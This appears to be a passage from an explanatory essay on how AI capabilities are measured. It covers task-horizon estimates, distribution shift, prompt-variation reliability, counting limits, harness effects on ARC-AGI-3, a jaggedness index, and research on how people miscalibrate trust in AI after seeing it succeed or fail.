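METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had expected the best 50% horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. Most of the human times in the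 new suite are estimates, so the length of the horizon is again less certain than its growth rate.

Agents do less well on work that employees assign them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of the company's own use of agents. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and Mythos Preview's slope should complete about 89% of 3-hour tasks. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's tasks and scoring differ from METR's, and the models may too. But a gap that large is hard to explain by the fitted curve alone.

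The investor Ramez Naam made a similar comparison at the 80% level, using internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Faisal reports that Naam put the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were about 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam estimates that the gap has roughly tripled since June.

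Some of that widening could come from how people use the agents. Employees tend to hand over harder work as agents improve, which holds down the success rate even if the agents are getting better at every kind of task. METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with complete instructions and a program that can score the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. An agent that writes a function correctly may still leave out the documentation a colleague needs, and only a human reviewer would count that as a failure.

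## What happens when the wording, the setting or the mix of tasks changes

When employees give an AI system harder work, the mix of tasks changes, which is one kind of distribution shift. The wording can also change, as when a customer phrases a familiar request in an unusual way. A system may also face cases outside the range it learned or was tested on, such as a list ten times longer than usual.

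The effect of a new mix of tasks is the easiest to predict. If the error rate on each type of task stays the same, the overall error rate is the average of those rates, weighted by each type's share of the new mix. New wording can change the error rates themselves, and nobody has measured them outside the tested range.

### When the mix changes

Suppose an agent gets 1% of password resets wrong, 5% of billing questions and 30% of contract disputes. On a benchmark with 50% resets, 30% billing questions and 20% disputes, it fails on 8% of tasks (0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%). At a company where 10% of requests are resets, 20% are billing questions and 70% are disputes, the same agent fails on about 22%.

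If wᵢ is the weight of task type i in the benchmark, vᵢ is its weight in use and eᵢ is the error rate on it, the failure rate changes by

Σ (vᵢ − wᵢ) eᵢ.

Here that is −0.4 × 1% − 0.1 × 5% + 0.5 × 30%, or about 14 percentage points. The extra disputes add 15 points, and the other two terms subtract about 1.

The economist Joshua Gans builds a model of AI purchasing on this effect in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). He shows that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. The model covers four decisions that people usually study separately: when to introduce a system, where to spend money on improving its reliability, whether to audit one's own tasks first, and when to check the output.

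In the example, the mix of tasks can change each decision. A rival agent with error rates of 4%, 8% and 20% fails on 8.4% of benchmark tasks, slightly more than the first agent, but would fail on only 16% of the company's tasks. Reducing the first agent's error rate on disputes from 30% to 20% would lower its overall failure rate by 2 percentage points on the benchmark and by 7 at the company. Gans likewise finds that better information about the work shifts investment towards targeted fixes whose value a public benchmark does not show.

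An audit of the company's tasks is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. If one agent were better on all three types of task, it would rank higher whatever the mix. A company that reviews every dispute must check 70% of the work, which contains 95% of the errors.

Gans concludes that providers should report performance by task category, so that buyers can apply their own weights. This works less well for rare categories. A benchmark of 500 tasks might include only five contract disputes, too few to tell an error rate of 10% from one of 30%. A company that handles mostly disputes would give those five results most of the weight, so its estimate of overall performance would also be unreliable.

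*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), also by Gans, describes another way users can meet weak spots more often than an average suggests. A bridge might have spans of 2 and 8 metres, with longer spans sagging more. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long span, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres.

In the full model, tasks lie along a line and the system knows the answers at randomly scattered points. Between these points it has to interpolate, and its expected error is largest in the middle of a wide gap. A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one, so the gap around it is, on average, twice as wide as the average gap.

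Doubling the density of known points halves the gaps on average but leaves their relative sizes the same. Gans offers this as a reason surprising failures persist while scores rise. Errors in wide and narrow gaps shrink in the same proportion, however, so this does not imply a lag by the ratio measure. The discrepancy between benchmark and experience also depends on the benchmark giving every gap equal weight. A benchmark that sampled tasks as users do would already reflect the 6.8 metres.

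### When the wording changes

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether language models could still do school arithmetic when the details changed. *GSM-Symbolic* turned 100 questions from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, especially when the numbers changed. They did much worse when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. For instance, when a problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, many models subtracted the five.

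Changing the names and numbers had little effect on the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 95% either way. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered its score by 32 points, but lowered the reasoning model o1-preview's score by only about 17.

Models may do better on a benchmark's original questions because those questions were in their training data. *LeakScale* (2026) shows that rewording the questions may not fully remove this advantage. The study trained Gemma and Mistral models on some SQL and Python benchmark tasks, and compared results on each family of tasks with and without that exposure. Exposure still raised accuracy by about 3 to 10 points after one kind of reformulation and 3 to 6 points after another.

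*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to more recent models, using everyday instructions. It starts with 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of requests where a program can check the response, such as "write a blog post of at least 400 words", and adds nine variants of each. Three rephrase the request, three add a compatible instruction, and three slightly change the requirement or the task, for example to "around 450 words".

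The paper's measure, *reliable@k*, is the share of test cases in which a model succeeds on all k versions of the prompt. It resembles pass^k, except that the prompt changes between attempts. GPT-5 had the highest reliable@10 of the 46 models.

| Model | Original prompts | Same prompt ten times (pass^10) | Ten versions (reliable@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
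| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | not given | 78.4% |

The drop from the first column to the last overstates the effect of wording, because passing all ten versions is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten 66% of the time, which is less often than it actually did.

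Comparing the last two columns is more informative. Llama 3.3 failed at least once on about 14% of prompts when the researchers repeated them unchanged, and on 29% when they varied them. The researchers ran the unchanged prompts at a temperature of 1 and the variants at zero, which put the unchanged prompts at a disadvantage. Changing the prompt therefore causes many failures that rerunning it would not reveal.

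Simple rephrasing reduced success the least for most models, though in the Princeton study it had made some agents considerably less accurate. GPT-5 succeeded on the original and all three variants in 90.4% of cases when the variants were rephrasings, 86.5% when they added an instruction, and 88.7% when they changed a requirement or the task. The changed versions can be harder as well as differently worded.

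Strong models followed limits on the number of words much more reliably than weaker ones. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 96% and got all ten versions of a prompt right in 88% of cases, while the figures for Qwen3-32B were 83% and 40%. The accuracies in this breakdown seem to be averages over all ten versions and not just the originals, because GPT-5's accuracy for writing in capitals is 80.4%, which is impossible on 25 original prompts. If so, the failures are concentrated in certain prompts. If each version failed independently at the average rate, GPT-5 would get all ten right in only 66% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 16%.

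In a trial with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues found that changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could also turn many successes into failures. When the model rated its confidence beforehand, its ratings scored 0.55 on discrimination between prompts it would pass and prompts it would fail, barely better than guessing. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activity scored 0.76.

Newer models are better at this. From the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, accuracy on the original prompts rose from 61.6% to 95.9%, and reliable@10 rose from 27.9% to 78.4%. The failure rate on the original prompts fell to about a ninth of its earlier level, while the share of cases with at least one failure in ten fell only to 30% of its earlier level.

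Arithmetic explains part of this lag. When a model fails often, nearly every group of ten contains a failure, so most groups still contain at least one even after a large early improvement. If failures had been independent, the two models' original error rates would have produced a similar lag.

Further training on similar variations also helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B's reliable@10 from about 35% to over 45%, while training on general instructions lowered it slightly.

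### Beyond the familiar range

Reweighting a benchmark can't predict performance on cases the benchmark doesn't contain. If a counting test stops at 100 items, a model that always fails above 200 can score 100%.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, looked for such limits in 126 language model versions. They gave each model a list such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many items it contained. The task needs no knowledge beyond counting, each list has one exact answer, and researchers can generate as many new lists as they like.

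The test began with 16 lists, each with a random length within 20% of 32 items. If a model's average error was below 5% of the target length, the test moved on to longer lists. Once the model failed, further tests narrowed down the longest length it could handle. Because the lengths varied, a model couldn't pass by always giving the same rough estimate.

Every model's limit was far below the amount of text its developer said it could process. Newer models often had higher limits. Below its limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave exact counts in a typical run. Just beyond it, the answers jumped to round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when these were far from the correct count.

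If the chance of error at each step were constant, accuracy would decline gradually rather than suddenly. A user who has seen dozens of correct counts gets no warning before the first wildly wrong one. Across all the models, about 5% of outputs contained no valid number, so the model had also stopped following the instruction to give one.

The counting limit depends on more than length. For several models, it changed with the repeated letter or the separator, sometimes with almost no change in the number of tokens. Reasoning versions of models often used several times as many tokens but gained little, and some had lower limits. GPT-5.4-mini also counted less accurately while also answering a reasoning or coding question. Irrelevant code of the same length did less harm, so the extra text alone can't explain the errors.

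Dai and Fan examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that made its first mistake at 27 items. While the model counted correctly, one pattern in this activity rose steadily with the count. The pattern disappeared at about the length where the answers went wrong. When the researchers inserted internal activity from lists of other lengths while the model was reading a list of 10, its answer changed.

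The researchers conclude that models count with a limited number of internal states, much as a person counts on their fingers, and start guessing when the states run out. The evidence is strongest for Gemma. A second open model showed similar patterns, but nobody outside the companies that make closed models can examine those models' internal activity this way.

One objection is that a model should use code to count, since a one-line program can count a million items without error. Dai and Fan turned off tools in all their tests, so their results describe models working unaided. Many products no longer work that way, and an agent that can run a program on a file does not have this limit.

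Code doesn't always remove the problem. If the list is in a chat message and the model has to copy it into the program, it may copy the wrong number of items. The model also has to identify when a task requires counting. Suppose an airline allows each customer three free changes, and a customer makes several during a long conversation about meals, seats and luggage. An agent that relies on its own tally may allow a fourth. Recording the changes in a database prevents this, as long as the agent records every one. Dai and Fan recommend this sort of external memory.

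### Accuracy on the line

Older work on images provides the best evidence that systems don't need a separate kind of progress to handle changed conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested many image classifiers on familiar data and on changed data, including satellite pictures from later years and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. Classifiers that did better on the familiar data nearly always did better on the changed data too.

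When the researchers plotted one accuracy against the other, the models lay close to a straight line. They first transformed both accuracies with the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, written Φ⁻¹, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on changed data) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data).

*Effective robustness* is a model's accuracy on the changed data minus the accuracy that the line predicts. If models that score 80% on familiar data usually score 60% on changed data, a model that scores 80% on familiar data and 68% on changed data has an effective robustness of 8 points.

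A model can stay on the line even if its failures decline more slowly under changed conditions than under ordinary ones. The table shows a made-up case with a = −0.6 and b = 1.

| Failures on familiar data | Failures on changed data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 15% | 3.0 |
| 1% | 4.2% | 4.2 |

From the first row to the second, accuracy rises by 15 points on familiar data and by 26 points on changed data. Failures fall to a quarter of their earlier level on familiar data, but only to about 37% on changed data. Because both accuracies rise, the result is evidence against a standstill or a decline, but it is compatible with a lag by the ratio measure.

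Some models do much better or worse on new data than the line predicts. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP and an older classifier both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the standard test of ordinary photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2% and the older classifier 25.2%. Sagawa and colleagues' larger networks, by contrast, did worse than expected on rare groups. Miller and colleagues found that a model's accuracy at detecting tumours in tissue from familiar hospitals was a poor guide to its accuracy on tissue from a new hospital.

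Dong and colleagues found a similar overall relationship in language models. The weakest of their open models had 58.0% accuracy on the original prompts and scored 22.2% on reliable@10, and models with higher accuracy generally had higher reliable@10 scores. But Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-4B had almost the same accuracy (84.3% and 85.2%), while their reliable@10 scores were about 9 points apart (61.6% and 52.5%).

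Counting follows the pattern less closely. Dai and Fan found only weak to moderate correlations between models' counting limits and their scores on benchmarks of science questions, software repair and abstract puzzles. A high score on those tests is therefore weak evidence of how long a model can keep an exact count without tools.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a benchmark designed to be unfamiliar. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves. People can solve all of the games.

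The best models now can too, with the right software around them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% on a set of unpublished games. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan, which is hard to explain as memorised answers.

However, the scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. A provider-specific adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newer models' scores.

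| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

GPT-6 Astra scored between 98.4% and 99.9% with the adapter at every reasoning setting from medium to maximum, but with the standard harness it scored 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at maximum. Longer reasoning makes up for only part of the drop in score when the standard harness discards the model's earlier work.

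OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels after OpenAI turned on two settings, one that kept the model's reasoning between moves and one that condensed long histories.

A business that connects the same model to its own software can therefore get either result, depending on how the software stores past work. The setting can make a model unreliable in ways that a benchmark score may not show, but developers can fix this without a better model.

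Smaller systems have improved as well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that use an open model with no internet access. The agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves, then save confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files. They scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The files serve as external memory, which Dai and Fan recommend for counting.

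The games may be less unfamiliar than they seem, because developers can't train models on the hidden games but can train them on the format. Faisal reports that the winning score in the competition for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, rose from 24% to 91% in a year. Dai and Fan argue that models improved on ARC-AGI-2 largely because developers trained them after its release, when the format was known. General progress could also explain the timing, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

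The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by GPT-6 Astra's models of the games. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world work. The games have exact rules and show the result of every move, whereas an office agent may get no sign that it has misunderstood a request.

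## Uneven skills and the trust they invite

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, but it got the wind direction in a photograph of a striped flag wrong on all three attempts. The wind was blowing towards the camera, and the model answered that it was blowing from right to left. The question comes from a test of 522 pictures and short videos described in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, while GPT-6 Astra, the best model, scored 53.6%.

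Jaggedness is relative to the usual human pattern of skills. A model that was good at recognising faces and bad at multiplying long numbers would not be very jagged, because most people are like that.

The contrast is greatest with mathematics. AI's results in 2026 include formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites both results, then asks models how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

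The exam, from Google DeepMind, has 544 such questions in families of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models got 96–98% right on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which requires consistent success across repeated attempts and related versions. Much of that drop is expected from repetition alone, since four independent attempts with a 97% chance each would all succeed only 89% of the time. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were in visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text and symbols.

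The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts and the failure looked absurd. The exam therefore shows that the newest models still make such mistakes, but their error rate on easy questions in general is probably lower than on the exam.

### Whether models can tell the time

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* illustrates jaggedness by contrasting olympiad mathematics with clock reading. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people.

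That contrast still holds, but it has weakened. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the scores at the benchmark's launch and a year later.

| ClockBench results | Best model | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13.3% | 89.1% | 76 points |
| AI Index 2026 | 50.1% | 90.1% | 40 points |
| September 2026 | 66.7% | 90.7% | 24 points |

The best model in the last row, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max, still misread a third of the clocks, three to four times as many as people did. It is one generation older than GPT-6 Astra, so the current best score may be higher.

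The rows are only roughly comparable, because the benchmark has changed. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported a score of 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the launch, while ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a later table, lists 18.9%. That 5.6-point difference can't account for a rise of 53 points.

Models also have trouble drawing clocks, which is a separate skill. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked image models for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Twenty current models got all three right in 34% of pictures, or about 70% per clock if the three were independent. When the request did not mention a time, two thirds of the pictures from all the models tested had every clock at 10:10, the time that watches nearly always show in advertisements. This error comes from training on common examples. With a drawn reference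 dial, the current models' success rate rose to 75%.

### Weaknesses that have gone

Some well-known weaknesses have disappeared. SimpleBench is a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles on which nine people averaged 83.7%. SimpleBench used to state that people still outperformed every model, including a version of Claude Fable that scored 81.9%, but that sentence is now crossed out.

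In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, agents turn about 20 photographs of an apartment into a floor plan. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now matches the human score of 0.586, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. People also find this task hard, so a model could match them and still make many mistakes.

Scores on the test with the flag are rising quickly with each release. OpenAI's rose from 31.2% with GPT-6 Sol to 46.6% with GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic's rose from 30.5% with Claude Opus 5 to 44.6% with Opus 5.5. All four scores are still far below the human score.

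Low scores on professional work with images are harder to interpret. In Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), agents use architectural drawings, engineering schematics and medical scans to produce reports and spreadsheets. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 57% on the harder grading criteria. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 103 of 161 questions correctly on all three attempts. The published results give no human scores for either test, so it is unclear whether the low scores reflect jagged weaknesses or tasks that are also hard for people.

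### Practice where answers can be checked

The most common explanation for jaggedness is that developers concentrate reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer. For example, a proof checker can grade many attempts at a theorem without a mathematician's help. Models get much less of this kind of practice at choosing research questions or writing tactful letters to grieving clients, because no program can reliably judge the results.

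Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that such training may increase jaggedness because it pushes a model towards specific goals, but they did not test this.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this gap matters for forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research, because most tests of that ability use tasks where success is easy to verify. In their own open-ended test, frontier agents did AI research and wrote papers about it, but expert reviewers rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

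That result is evidence of a gap, but one round of tests can't show that the gap is growing. To test that, the group would have to give successive models the same kind of open-ended work, which it plans to do. Reviewers also reject many papers by people, so a comparison with human researchers under the same conditions would help. METR's finding that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result also suggests a gap, although it came from earlier models.

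Clock reading doesn't fit the simplest version of this explanation. A clock face has one right answer, and a program can draw as many correctly labelled clocks as a developer wants, yet in 2025 the best models misread nearly nine in ten clocks. Checkable skills are easy to train, but developers still have to decide to train them. Illingworth thinks models improved at clocks because clock reading had become a benchmark.

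On this account, models have two kinds of weakness. Tasks involving mugs and clocks are easy to check but were neglected by developers, and models should improve at them soon after a benchmark draws attention to them. Progress in research taste and tact should be slower because attempts can't be graded easily.

Detailed marking schemes make this division less clear. The benchmark that tests work with drawings and scans breaks each task into about 70 weighted criteria, and another AI model grades the result against them. Developers can use such scores to train models as well as test them. Some open-ended work may therefore become checkable, to the extent that the criteria cover what matters. If the criteria include a cracked beam shown in a drawing, the grader can confirm that a report mentions it, but it will miss any problem the criteria leave out.

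Vision may have its own difficulties. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that high-level reasoning was easier for computers than basic perception. In the older ClockBench table, models built to reason at length did worse than related models that were not. Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its "thinking" version, while GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8% and GPT-5 Pro 11.1%. The longer reasoning may have led the models away from a correct first impression, or the extra training may have weakened their vision. The disadvantage did not last, since the leader in September 2026 was a reasoning model.

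### An index of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure jaggedness as a single number. They first convert the model's score on each task into a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations by which it is above or below the human average. If the model scores x on a task where people average μ with a standard deviation of σ, its z-score is

z = (x − μ) / σ.

They then clip the z-score to between −C and C, where C might be 3, so that one enormous value can't dominate the result. The *jaggedness index*, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks:

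J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ],

where z̄ is their average. J is 0 for a model that is equally far above or below people on every task. Its maximum is C, which a model reaches if half its scores are at the upper limit and half at the lower.

The paper's worked example compares two generations of Gemini on AIME, a mathematics contest with a maximum score of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

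| | Human average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02)/2 = 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47)/2 = 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks, and it is less jagged because it improved more on the puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak.

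Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, and two tasks can't show that models in general are becoming smoother. The result also depends on which people set the standard. The AIME average comes from students who had qualified for a difficult contest, while the ARC average comes from a broader group. If the general public set the standard for mathematics, both models' scores would probably reach the upper limit of 3, which would lower the index from 2.01 to 1.26.

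Clipping can also make a very uneven model look even. Suppose a model is 4 standard deviations above people at writing and 12 above them at programming. Without clipping, its index would be 4. With C = 3, both scores become 3 and the index is 0, as it would be for any model at least 3 standard deviations above people at every skill. Clipping can also hide a widening gap. A model that is 1 standard deviation above people at reading images and 3 above them at programming has an index of 1. If its programming score rose to 10, the index would stay at 1, because clipping reduces the 10 to 3.

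Tests with a maximum score cause the opposite distortion. A model with perfect marks on both tests in the two-task example would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, which give an index of 0.47, even though it would have no weakness on either test.

The index's biggest drawback as a measure of tail failures is that it is an average. If a model is 2 standard deviations above people on 99 tasks and 2 below them on the hundredth, its index is only 0.40. That is less than half of Gemini 3 Pro's, even though the hypothetical model has a far worse weakness. Morris and colleagues also recommend publishing the full profile of scores, which would reveal the low score on the hundredth task. A user deciding which tasks to give a model needs that profile much more than the index.

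### Why strength in one task invites trust in another

People who see a model do something difficult tend to expect it to manage something easier. The inference runs roughly as follows:

1. This system did a hard task well.
2. Whoever can do the hard task can almost always do the easy one.
3. So this system can almost certainly do the easy one.

The second premise is true of people, and they rely on it constantly. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, a student who does well on the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, because the exam requires understanding that carries over to the job. Suppose 90 of 100 job applicants can read a technical drawing, and 20 of those 90 can also design a bridge. An employer who learns that an applicant can design bridges can stop worrying about the drawings, since the chance that the applicant can read them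 rises from 90% to 100%.

The second premise doesn't hold for AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol Max can do mathematics that most people can't, but it correctly reads only two out of three clocks. Someone who has seen only its mathematics would overestimate how reliably it can tell the time.

AI models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others, which may be why the inference feels safe. GPT-6 Astra's successes in mathematics are therefore some evidence that it reads pictures better than an older model does, but poor evidence that it reads them well. The inference depends on a stronger premise, that people and models find the same tasks hard, and a correlation between models' scores does not establish it.

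People who misjudge a system's strengths may also trust it mostly with the tasks it handles worst, which is the costly mix in Gans's model of AI purchasing.

### How people generalise from a model's answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured this inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed participants a question that a language model or a person had answered, told them whether the answer was correct, and asked whether the same respondent would get another question right. The survey collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 kinds of task. Participants were fairly good at predicting other people and much worse at predicting models.

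The researchers then used these judgements to work out which questions people would trust each model to answer. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would give them.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. A small model makes obvious mistakes, so people trust it with only 10 questions, and it gets 9 right. A large model makes a better impression, so people trust it with 50, and it gets 42 right. If a mistake does five times as much harm as a right answer does good, the small model has a higher net benefit, with 9 − 5 = 4 against 42 − 40 = 2. The large model may well be better on every question, but people give it too many that it can't answer.

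GPT-4 is now outdated, and current models would get most of those questions right. But the survey was about people's expectations, and better models change those only if people learn from them. The participants also judged from very little evidence, whereas a regular user may have seen hundreds of answers.

In laboratory experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people assumed that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. They therefore inferred too much from an AI's success on problems people find hard and from its failure on problems people find easy. In a field experiment with a parenting-advice chatbot, users lost more trust when an unhelpful answer was unlike what they would have expected from a person, even though it was no less helpful than a more humanlike answer.

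Jaggedness can lead people to trust a system too little as well as too much. An engineer who sees a model misread a flag may refuse its help with a calculation it would have got right. This mistake usually does less harm, since the engineer loses time instead of building something unsafe, but it still matters when the model is better than the engineer.

Research on robots suggests that trust also carries over more between tasks that seem alike. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human–Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2020) had people watch either a robot doing household tasks or a simulated self-driving car driving and parking. Before and after watching, they rated how much they would trust it with other tasks. Seeing a success or failure changed their trust more for tasks similar to the one they had seen.

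Similar tasks often differ in difficulty for language models, so success on one is an unreliable guide to success on another. Kelly and colleagues built their exam from families of near-identical questions because a model may solve one version and fail the next. Dai and Fan found that changing the repeated letter or the separator in a list could change how far a model counted correctly.

One system's failure can also lower people's trust in another. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, told people about a mistake by a government algorithm or by a human official. Those who heard about the algorithm were more likely to expect another algorithm to fail than those who heard about the official were to expect another official to fail. People seemed to regard algorithms as similar to one another. A person who thinks this way may hold an old model's mistakes against a new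 one that no longer makes them.

### Consultants and a task outside the model's range

The best-known experiment on the downsides of jaggedness also popularized the word. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after a short briefing on how to use it well.

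About half the consultants worked on product development, which meant inventing ideas for a new shoe, choosing between them and writing the marketing. Those who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher than those who didn't.

The others had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of sales figures and notes from interviews with managers. The spreadsheet seemed to settle the question, but details in the notes changed the answer. The researchers designed the problem so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong while a careful person could get it right.

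Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% reached the correct recommendation. Between 60% and 70% of those using GPT-4 did so, on average about 19 percentage points lower, which made wrong recommendations more than twice as common. Graders still rated the AI users' written recommendations higher in quality, even when the recommendation was wrong.

Consultants who received the briefing were right about 60% of the time, compared with 70% for those who had only the model. The briefing may have made them more confident in the model without teaching them to recognise this kind of problem.

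The experiment shows that skilled professionals can do worse with AI than without it when they can't see that a task is beyond the model. It doesn't show how often that happens in real work, because the researchers deliberately picked a task beyond the model. It also doesn't prove that trust spread from one task to another. Each consultant worked on only one of the two kinds of problem, so those advising on brands hadn't first watched GPT-4 succeed at designing shoes. They may have trusted it because of earlier experience, its reputation, or how well its answer read.

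A 2026 model would probably pick up the details in the interview notes, so the specific result is out of date. The same thing could still happen with any task that a current model fails without visible signs of trouble.

### Fluent explanations

A person who explains a diagnosis clearly and at length probably knows some medicine. Language models can explain wrong answers as clearly as right ones, so a clear explanation is another sign of competence that is useful for judging people but not AI.

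In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed participants questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Their estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did.

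The researchers then changed the explanations but kept the answers the same. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure" for doubtful answers, people's estimates became more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the response linked to sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

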